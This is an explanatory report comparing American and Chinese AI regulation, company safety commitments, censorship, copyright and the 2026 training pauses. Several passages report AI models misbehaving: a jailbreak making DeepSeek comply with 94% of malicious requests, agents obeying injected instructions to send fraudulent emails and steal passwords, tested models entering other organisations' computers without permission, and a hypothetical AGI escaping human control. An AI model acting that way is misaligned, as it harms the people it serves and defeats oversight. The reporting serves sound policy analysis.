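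From 1 January 2027, **New York's RAISE Act** will require a safety plan similar to California's and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours.

**Illinois's SB 315** is the third state law that the Future of Life Institute lists as in force or due to take effect. The institute gave its reviewers the relevant parts of all three laws as a baseline for judging companies.

The risks listed in California's SB 53 hardly overlap with the 31 in the Chinese standard. SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, which China's generative AI measures exempt. Large developers must summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But SB 53 mostly requires a company to publish a plan and follow it, and the company decides how strict the plan is. A $1 million fine is also tiny for a company with billions in revenue.

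Lawsuits are a more expensive threat. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides and self-harm that they blame on chatbots, and a jury found Meta liable for $375 million in a case about children's safety. Chinese regulators can stop an unacceptable product before its release, whereas American courts usually act after someone has suffered harm. Uncertainty about future lawsuits may make American companies careful even where there are no regulations.

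### What companies promise about severe risks

Chinese companies have made safety commitments too. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed commitments organised by a government-backed Chinese industry alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open. Zhipu had already signed the international commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, whose signatories promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks, explaining which dangerous abilities they would test for and what they would do if they found them.

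By June 2026, neither Zhipu, Alibaba nor DeepSeek had published one, according to the Future of Life Institute. Five American companies had. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed the signed commitments of the companies without frameworks as "generic and used only as a reference". Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using evidence available up to 3 June. The grades of the eight American and Chinese companies were:

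| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
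| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. But Anthropic scores two points higher than xAI, a gap almost twice as large as the one between the two countries' averages. Mistral, a French company under much stricter European law, scores lowest at 0.33.

The Chinese companies do worst on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous abilities before release. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess. The companies do better on current harms, which includes results on safety benchmarks and the record of actual incidents. Alibaba and Zhipu got a C-, better than Meta or xAI. This fits Chinese law, which requires checks on chatbots' answers but not tests for dangerous abilities.

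The reviewers rejected the argument that following the law is enough. They thought leaving everything to the government amounted to "complete passivity" about the dangers of highly advanced AI. A Chinese executive could reply that a company in China can't easily publish its own view of which risks matter most, because the Party regards deciding that as its own job. The index partly allows for this by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers is Yi Zeng, who heads a government-linked AI safety institute in Beijing.

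The index has other weaknesses. It relies mostly on public documents, so a secretive company with good safety practices would get a poor grade. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for restrictions on superintelligence. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another is whether a company has reported to a G7 scheme, although China isn't in the G7. Both indicators belong to the information sharing category. Even without that category, the top four American companies still score higher than all the Chinese companies, and xAI still scores lower than Zhipu and Alibaba.

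American companies' promises aren't very firm either. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They still publish more about their testing than Chinese companies do.

### Official tests of Chinese safeguards

In September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports three large differences:

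- With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions that had nothing to do with the user's task. In a simulation, some of them sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
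- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did.

These results suggest that DeepSeek's training was quite effective at producing politically acceptable answers but left the model easy to misuse. The announcement has an obvious political purpose, though. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declares that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Still, the difference between 94% and 8% is too large to blame on bias alone. The models are also more than a year old, so the results don't show how secure DeepSeek's current models are.

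UK AISI and CAISI tested a more recent model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write software exploits or carry out attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

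The test results don't show that K3's safeguards are weaker than American ones, because the testers had switched the American safeguards off. The larger difference is how companies release their models. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights less than two weeks after launch. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to ignore its safeguards, while a company that keeps its weights private can improve its safeguards later or block a dangerous user. Publishing weights is legal in both countries, and Meta and OpenAI have also published some of theirs.

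### Concordia AI's more favourable account

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, thinks Westerners underestimate China's efforts. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, argued in *Time* in August 2025 that Chinese leaders regard safety as a condition for fast progress. He pointed out that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined. Chinese papers on the safety of frontier AI had more than doubled in a year, and the government's national emergency plan now mentions AI. Regulators had removed over 3,500 AI products that broke the rules.

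The last figure is the best evidence that China enforces its AI rules, but it mostly concerns ordinary consumer products. The campaign targeted apps, small programs inside other apps, and agents. It doesn't show that regulators have ever stopped a leading company from building a more capable model.

China's government-backed *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, covers severe risks that the chatbot standard's list of 31 omits, including loss of human control and the use of AI to help make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is only guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

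In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a framework much like those of American companies. It sets "red lines" that a model must never cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. A model that crosses neither is in a green zone and can follow ordinary procedures. One that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over release, and crossing a red line calls for stopping development or deployment. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for abilities such as hacking, helping to make biological weapons, deceiving people and copying themselves. None crossed a red line, though many crossed yellow lines, especially for persuasion.

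This work shows that Chinese researchers know how to test for severe risks and take them seriously. But companies don't have to adopt the framework, and the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index have published nothing comparable. DeepSeek did include safety tests in its *Nature* paper on R1 in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. Concordia is better informed than most foreign critics, but it works with Chinese developers and helped write the framework, so it has reason to emphasise progress.

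Tse and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers disagree less about the facts than about how much rules and research should count when companies publish few test results. Companies' conduct matters more than rules and research in judging the claim that Chinese developers work under looser constraints, and the critics have better evidence about that conduct.

### Military work

AI companies in both countries accept few limits on military work. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their bans on military use, according to the Future of Life Institute. The US government accuses DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba of helping the Chinese military. Zhipu and Alibaba deny this.

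Some American limits on AI have cost companies money. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use its model without restrictions, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its rules still allow a great deal. When reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude had played a part in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used it. He added that such use wouldn't break Anthropic's rules because a human had made the final decision.

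A Chinese company would find it much harder than an American one to refuse the army publicly, so it is difficult to tell whether Chinese companies support military work willingly or reluctantly, or whether they support it less than Washington claims.

### Public attitudes

People in China are much more positive about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

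Attitudes to personal data differ in the same direction, as far as the surveys can be compared. In a 2022 survey that Shen and Kessler cite, only 19% of Chinese consumers were unwilling to give personal information in return for good personalised services. In another study, 39% of Chinese respondents wanted to keep the current number of surveillance cameras in their community and 38% wanted more. In the United States, over 90% of people said in a 2015 survey that it was important to control who could get information about them, and 70% did not trust companies and the government to handle data responsibly when using AI. The questions differed, so the exact percentages aren't comparable, and most of the answers predate ChatGPT.

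It is also hard to know how frankly people in China answer such questions. Shen and Kessler cite a survey in which 91% of Chinese people said they trusted their government, compared with 37% of Americans. Some of that trust is surely real, after decades of rapid growth, but respondents may also be cautious about criticising the government to a stranger. This objection applies less to the Ipsos result because it is about products rather than the state.

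### Which country is stricter

The table compares the two countries on the six kinds of ethical constraint. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, and stricter constraints don't necessarily slow a developer down.

| Kind of constraint | Stricter on paper | Stricter in enforcement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-ethics review | China, since its rules also cover AI research without human subjects | Unclear, because the Chinese system for AI is new and companies mostly review themselves | High on paper, low on enforcement |
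| Privacy law | China for companies, the United States for the government | Unclear for companies; the United States for the government | Medium |
| Content control | China, by a wide margin | China | High |
| Limits on military use | The United States, slightly, through some companies' own rules | The United States, slightly | Low |
| Product-safety law | China for consumer chatbots, California for catastrophic risks | China before release, the United States afterwards through the courts | Medium |
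| Developers' own safety commitments | The United States | The United States, except for xAI | Fairly high for the companies in the index, low for ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot, which it doesn't grade |

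## Whether looser rules speed up AI development

Looser rules have sped up the development of some kinds of AI, most clearly facial recognition in China. There is much less evidence that they speed up work on frontier models. Most of the rules that differ between countries apply to the products a company sells, and those that apply to training have so far raised developers' costs more than they have slowed development.

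### Police cameras and facial recognition

The older prediction that China would win was based largely on how much data it had. In their 2020 Belfer Center essay, Allison and Schmidt called China "the Saudi Arabia of the twenty-first century's most valuable commodity". WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, compared with Apple Pay's 22 million in the United States, so Chinese companies could record far more about what people bought. Chinese teams also took the top five places in a 2018 facial-recognition contest.

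*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) is the best test of this argument. Chinese police forces hire private firms to analyse footage from street cameras, and the firms can use the footage to train their own software. Some cities have far more cameras than others, so some contracts come with far more data.

The economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They called a firm's first police contract "data-rich" if the local authorities had bought more cameras per resident than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise. They compared how many software products each group released before and after the contract. Both groups worked for the police, so the effects of the money, prestige and political connections that come with a government contract should largely cancel out, and the remaining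 difference should be the effect of the extra data.

Three years after the contract, the data-rich firms had gained 1.9 more commercial products than the data-scarce firms, an increase of 20.2% on the level before the contract. With the study's margin of error, the range is about 0.8 to 2.9 products. Data-rich firms also gained 2.9 more products for government customers, an increase of 51.9%. The data helped with both kinds of product, even though police work could have left these firms with less time for commercial software. For example, a program that follows a suspect from one street camera to another can be adapted to follow shoppers around a store.

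The two groups released software at similar rates before their contracts. The result also held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, counted only major releases, or looked only at firms working outside their home province.

The study counts products but doesn't measure how much firms earned from them, and the program that sorted products by type of customer was right only 72% of the time. Data-scarce firms also released about 5.8 more commercial products in the three years after their contracts, so extra data accounts for only about a quarter of the growth that followed a data-rich contract.

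Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* described an earlier version of the research as evidence that states like China may have an "inherent and decisive advantage" in facial recognition. The published study raises this only as a question, and it has no data from outside China to answer it. It also measures how much companies benefit from getting the state's data, not how much they benefit from weak privacy rules. A democracy could share data too, and the economists mention a contract between Britain's National Health Service and Amazon as a possible case.

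### Why the advantage doesn't carry over to frontier models

Street-camera footage is almost exactly the data a facial-recognition program needs, but language models learn mainly from text on the public internet, which developers in both countries can use.

China's private stores of text don't give the country as a whole an advantage either. Qian points out that WeChat and the social network Rednote block other companies' data-collecting programs, and that Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with one another. DeepSeek, for example, couldn't train on everything in WeChat even if Tencent, which owns WeChat, could.

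Surveillance helps even less with post-training, which relies on specially made material such as expert solutions to engineering problems. City cameras don't produce this material, and Qian says the Chinese industry that supplies it is at a very early stage compared with the American one.

Embodied AI may be an exception, since a huge archive of street-camera video could help a robot learn about the physical world. But a robot also has to learn from its own actions, which those cameras don't record.

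### The time that censorship takes

Content controls burden Chinese developers more than their foreign competitors. If rules slow AI development, these controls should have slowed it in China.

For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous Bit Wise asked Chinese lawyers in 2024 how the filing process works in practice. Before launching a chatbot, a company gives the provincial internet regulator test accounts. If the regulator doesn't like the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again. One lawyer said it isn't really possible to fail, but a company can be stuck in this loop for a long time.

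Nobody outside the government has good figures on how long filing takes. Sheehan (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that some companies waited several months when the rules were new, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. He thinks enforcement has since become much more streamlined because officials have learned how the technology works.

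The number of completed filings fits that account. The regulator had accepted 190 models by August 2024 and 346 services by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* reports a total of 988 by the end of June 2026. The average rose from about 20 a month between the first two dates to over 40 a month between the last two. More companies may have applied, so the increase doesn't prove that each one waited less.

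Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (July 2024) suggested that political control could slow China's AI development more than American chip restrictions. Companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should refuse to answer. Axios argued that this work took staff and computing power away from improving the models.

Running the tests themselves probably takes very little computing power. If a model answers 70,000 questions at 500 tokens (fragments of text) each, it generates 35 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much calculation as generating one. A full round of tests would therefore use less than a millionth of the compute that went into V3's pre-training, and a hundred rounds would use less than a ten-thousandth.

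Staff time and delays cost more, though companies can now outsource part of the work. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report on Chinese agencies that prepare chatbots to pass the government's tests.

### Does censorship make models less capable?

The best evidence comes from people who have removed the censorship from DeepSeek's R1. Some retrained it on factual answers to forbidden questions, and others found and edited the parameters most closely linked to censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reviews both approaches and reports that the altered models kept most of their reasoning ability and benchmark performance. So R1's censorship seems largely separate from its mathematical ability.

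R1 can stop reasoning step by step when a question mixes a technical problem with a politically sensitive one. An analyst who asked it to model the economic effects of a blockade of Taiwan might therefore get a worse answer, though someone debugging software wouldn't notice a difference.

These experiments also can't show what a model loses when its developer filters the training data, because later editing can't restore text the model never saw. A rule on training data could have done much more harm than the tests do, and Beijing nearly introduced one. A 2023 draft required all sources of training data to comply with the government's information controls. Chinese developers were then building on foreign open models such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included Reddit and Wikipedia. *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star, reports that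 the rule would have set these developers back by months. The final version applied the controls only to model output that the public could see.

Beijing changed a rule that threatened to delay the training of new models, and that retreat is more revealing than the test questions. Companies still complain about the remaining rules. Zhipu warned investors in its stock-market filing that regulators might find it in breach of the content rules, with serious legal and financial consequences.

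Sheehan argues that during these years China had the world's most burdensome AI rules and still largely caught up with the United States, because capital, talent and computing power matter more than regulation. The rules didn't prevent rapid progress, but nobody knows how fast China would have advanced without them.

The same period can also support the argument that looser rules help. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes Beijing as loosening its restrictions from 2022 to early 2025 to boost growth, after its crackdown on technology companies. Chinese AI therefore caught up while Beijing was adding many AI rules but relaxing its restrictions overall, and timing alone can't show which of these mattered.

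### Copyright

Copyright is one of the few American constraints that directly affect what data goes into a frontier model. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American developers lost the right to train on copyrighted work. Newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI at the time, so it had a strong interest in having that argument accepted.

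American courts have allowed AI companies to train on copyrighted books without permission, at least in the best-known rulings. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could legally train Claude on books without the authors' permission, but that it had no right to keep a library of millions of pirated copies. Anthropic settled the piracy part of the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The settlement required it to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

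In the same month as the settlement, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors. The settlement cost more than a tenth of that, which was painful for Anthropic and more than a small start-up could have survived. But the settlement didn't take Claude off the market or force Anthropic to train a new model from scratch. Anthropic had also bought and scanned millions of printed books, which was a legal way to get much of the same text for more money.

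Chinese developers face copyright law too. In February 2024 a court in Guangzhou held an AI service liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, but awarded only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) in damages. If Chinese courts keep awarding sums this small, copyright will cost a Chinese developer almost nothing.

So Chinese developers probably have a financial advantage here. An advantage in the data itself is harder to find, because developers in both countries have used pirated books. In a 2024 paper on one of its models, DeepSeek listed about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a library of pirated works, and Meta used similar libraries for Llama.

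American developers can afford the cost for now because they have more money than their Chinese rivals. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case but said that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. If higher courts agreed with him and ordered companies to delete models or license every book, copyright could delay American developers by months.

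### Refusing military work

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the standard example of American ethics helping China. Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against it, and in June 2018 Google announced that it wouldn't renew its contract. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

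Google's exit from Maven may have slowed the Pentagon, but there is no sign that it slowed Google's research. Four months later Google published BERT, one of the most influential language models of its time. In 2022 Google fell behind OpenAI in chatbots, but OpenAI's rules also banned military use at the time. OpenAI released GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 before it dropped that ban in January 2024.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a harder test because the government retaliated. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, without Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In March 2026, after negotiations failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk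 under two laws. This let it bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a court in California struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind the second designation doesn't require hostile intent. The judges accepted the Pentagon's worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. Anthropic had challenged the September ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

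The lost contract was worth less than a seventh of the copyright settlement. The larger risk is that Pentagon contractors stop using Claude. The Washington ruling doesn't by itself require them to. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a contractor has to remove Anthropic's products only if the Pentagon tells it to in writing.

The dispute hasn't obviously hurt Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models on Artificial Analysis's index in late November, more than eight months into the dispute. Some damage could still come if lost customers leave Anthropic with less money for chips.

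### Europe's earlier lag

Europe may seem to be the clearest case of strict rules holding AI back. Its demanding privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018, and its broad AI Act came into force in August 2024. No European company competes with OpenAI or DeepSeek at the frontier, though France's Mistral is trying to.

Europe lagged in AI before the AI Act, so the Act can't have caused the lag. In 2020 Allison and Schmidt listed the "Seven Giants of the AI age": Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. None of them is European. The youngest, Facebook, was founded in 2004, so Europe had already fallen behind in creating companies like these long before the GDPR.

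A shortage of money explains more of Europe's lag in AI than regulation does. Stanford's AI Index for 2023 counted about $249 billion of private investment in American AI companies between 2013 and 2022, and about $7 billion in German ones. Britain had a leading AI laboratory, DeepMind, but Google bought it in 2014. Britain has since left the European Union and has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet no independent British company has reached the frontier of AI either.

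European rules delay products. Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT there for about a month in 2023, and Google launched its chatbot in the European Union months later than in the United States. Neither had much effect on models the companies had already trained in America. A European start-up would suffer more, because it depends on European customers to fund the training of its next model. The GDPR may therefore have made Europe's position worse, but Europe's many other disadvantages make the effect of regulation hard to isolate.

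### What the gene-edited babies show about being first

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the world's first gene-edited babies, twin girls whose embryos he had altered to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, partly because there were safer ways to prevent infection. China was first in this case because a researcher ignored an ethical limit.

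China had rules against what He Jiankui did, but oversight failed. In 2003 China had banned implanting embryos used for research, and the authorities found that he had forged an ethics approval. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and in 2021 China made implanting a gene-edited embryo a crime.

The main obstacle to He Jiankui's experiment was permission. He used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that other scientists had developed years earlier, and many laboratories could have done the same experiment but chose not to. With AGI, the main obstacle is that nobody has shown how to build it. A developer also needs tens of thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide than a few embryos. His experiment also did not put China ahead in genetics, because it used an existing method and other scientists did not want to copy it.

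The comparison would be much closer if several laboratories knew how to take the last step to AGI but held back because it was dangerous. Suppose they believed a model would reach AGI if they let it redesign itself without supervision. A laboratory with weak oversight could then be first by going ahead. The Chinese government might punish the laboratory afterwards, but that would be little use if the system had already escaped human control.

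He's case also suggests that Beijing might be permissive about AI until something goes badly wrong, and then become strict very quickly. After a Xiaomi car in assisted-driving mode crashed in March 2025 and killed three students, regulators slowed down approvals of self-driving systems, although carmakers had been preparing for mass production.

### Which rules reach the training of frontier models

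Copyright and privacy law affect training directly because they can take data away from a developer. China's checks on training data also affect it directly, but only for models meant for the public. Ethics review could in principle stop a project before training begins, but China's ethics review system for AI is too new to have a track record. Censorship affects post-training, and its effect on R1 outside politics looks small.

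Filing and labelling rules, limits on companion chatbots and refusals of military work affect products and customers, but they can also slow the next model indirectly. If a company sells each model for a year before replacing it, a three-month wait for approval costs it about a quarter of that model's sales, leaving it less money for chips. This matters more to a Chinese start-up than to OpenAI, which can raise billions from investors. A Chinese company can reduce the loss by launching abroad or selling to businesses while it waits.

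Judging from these cases, China's looser rules on state surveillance help it with surveillance cameras, and its looser enforcement of copyright saves its developers money. Neither has given Chinese developers a measurable lead in training frontier models. In America, privacy law, copyright and limits on military use haven't stopped or noticeably delayed training so far.

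## How much time safety commitments cost

American companies' own safety decisions have interrupted the training of frontier models, which American law has not done. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed some training because they didn't trust their safeguards. Among the delays with a stated length, the longest is at least six weeks, while China's best models trail the best American ones by about seven months.

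### Four kinds of cost

A safety commitment can require a developer to spend staff time and compute on safety, delay a release for testing, restrict who may use a finished model, or stop training. Stopping training slows the development of more capable models directly. Spending staff time and compute on safety also slows it, but only if they would otherwise have gone into building models.

OpenAI now runs automatic monitors that look for unauthorised behaviour while its models train. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitors add roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference they cover. Inference means running a model rather than updating its parameters. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of it because the model attempts each problem many times. If a ten-week training run consisted entirely of monitored inference, and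 the monitors shared its chips, the run would take 12 weeks. The real slowdown is smaller because updating the parameters also takes compute, but it recurs with every run. Even a 5% slowdown would add up to more than two weeks a year.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million worth of compute to investigate a security incident in July. That is at most a hundredth of what Anthropic paid to settle its copyright case.

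How much time a developer loses by reassigning staff depends on what work they stop doing. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. That delayed features more than models. Anthropic also took some researchers off pre-training and reinforcement learning, which affects models directly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late November the company had moved dozens more technical staff to safety and security, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving over 100 others.

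Testing before release slows a company's progress in capability less than it seems to, because the company can use the model internally and start training its successor while outsiders test it. The month that scaling01 thinks American safety testing adds therefore mostly delays customers' access. The testing also doesn't always work. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks didn't reveal how badly its models would behave in that summer's incidents.

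Waiting does slow capability progress if a company also stops using the new model for research. Anthropic plans to try this for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, with an exception for safety and security work. If the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one did, 14 days without it would set Anthropic's research back two to three days.

A company that restricts a release mainly loses sales. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, quotes an October post in which Dario Amodei said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic's own employees had access to Mythos Preview by late February, so the company lost customers and reputation more than capability. Lower sales can still leave a company with fewer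 chips later, though restricting a model also keeps competitors without access from distilling it.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had got into other organisations' computers without permission. Most of the pauses that followed appear in the companies' own accounts, chiefly OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the table, "environment" means a set of simulated tasks and tools that a model practises with during reinforcement learning.

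| Date | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Length | Share of a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Discarded part of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning | 3 days of training | 1% |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement-learning environments | About a month | 14% |
| July to August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | 2 weeks | 7% |
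| Until 28 August 2026 | OpenAI | Its largest reinforcement-learning run | About 5 weeks, if the hold began in late July | 16% |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | "Several weeks", longer for some | Unknown |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | 5% |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite | None directly |
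| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least 6 weeks | At least 20% |
| Announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Indefinite | None directly |

The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives the dates of OpenAI's September pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to 28 September and says OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns about it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, describes the hold on Anthropic's releases. Anthropic had updated its Fable and Mythos models earlier in November, so it had new products to sell during the hold.

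The largest training delay is Anthropic's postponement of pre-training. Amodei (2026) announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading. Anthropic wants the time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. Smaller research projects continue, and the company may extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress.

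Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pre-training, so outsiders can't check the delay. It also points out that the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect model weights. The two delays are almost certainly the same one, so counting both would exaggerate the time lost. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

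### Comparing the pauses with China's lag

OpenAI's two-week pause was about 7% as long as China's lag, but it probably didn't reduce the American lead by 7%.

One reason is that most of these pauses were partial. OpenAI says its summer pause "did not halt all research", and a company can use idle chips for other experiments. The April freeze at Anthropic stopped changes to environments and did not necessarily stop any training. But a pause can delay work for longer than its official length. OpenAI says securing its research systems delayed frontier research, and many Astra projects were still waiting to restart when the two weeks ended.

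The American lead also depends on whichever American company is ahead, and the companies didn't all pause together. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Suppose the leading American company is seven months ahead of China and the second is five months ahead. If only the leader paused for six months, the second company would move into first place, and the American lead would shrink by two months. It would shrink by the full six months only if every leading American company paused.

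OpenAI lost at most seven weeks to its pauses, or just under a quarter of China's lag. That limit assumes it stopped completely from 21 July, when it announced the July incident, to 28 August, and again for 11 days in September. Anthropic's limit is harder to calculate because it hasn't said exactly how long it paused its riskier environments. Both companies postponed some work and did other work sooner, so the true losses are probably well below these limits.

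Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of China, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a six- to 12-month lead. The arithmetic is fair, although Amodei has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large.

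Evidence in the same report suggests that safety work hasn't held Anthropic back much overall. With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thinks much of the increase came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic might have gone even faster without its pauses, but they were too small to cancel the acceleration.

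The six-week delay might protect the American lead, because it is partly meant to prevent theft. If stealing a model's weights would erase a seven-month lead, cutting the chance of theft by 20 percentage points would justify a six-week delay. A smaller reduction would be enough if the new security also protected later models. China would still need chips to run and improve a stolen model, so this calculation may overstate the damage.

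### How competition weakens safety commitments

Anthropic once promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

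Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused to introduce safety measures and the others didn't, it would fall behind and have less influence over the rest of the industry, while its competitors' models would be no safer. The policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its promises if other developers made no similar ones, though many people had understood it as a binding commitment to stop.

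A promise to pause matters most when competition is close, because a company with a comfortable lead can wait with little risk of being overtaken. If Anthropic pauses only when it is well ahead, the promise doesn't apply when the temptation to take risks is greatest.

Anthropic's critics also doubt its motives. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October prospectus, the blogger thezvi concludes that Anthropic won't do most kinds of pacing unless the whole industry does. He adds that its core business plan is to automate AI research, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. In the days around its stock-market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and more than 100 protesters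 gathered outside its headquarters.

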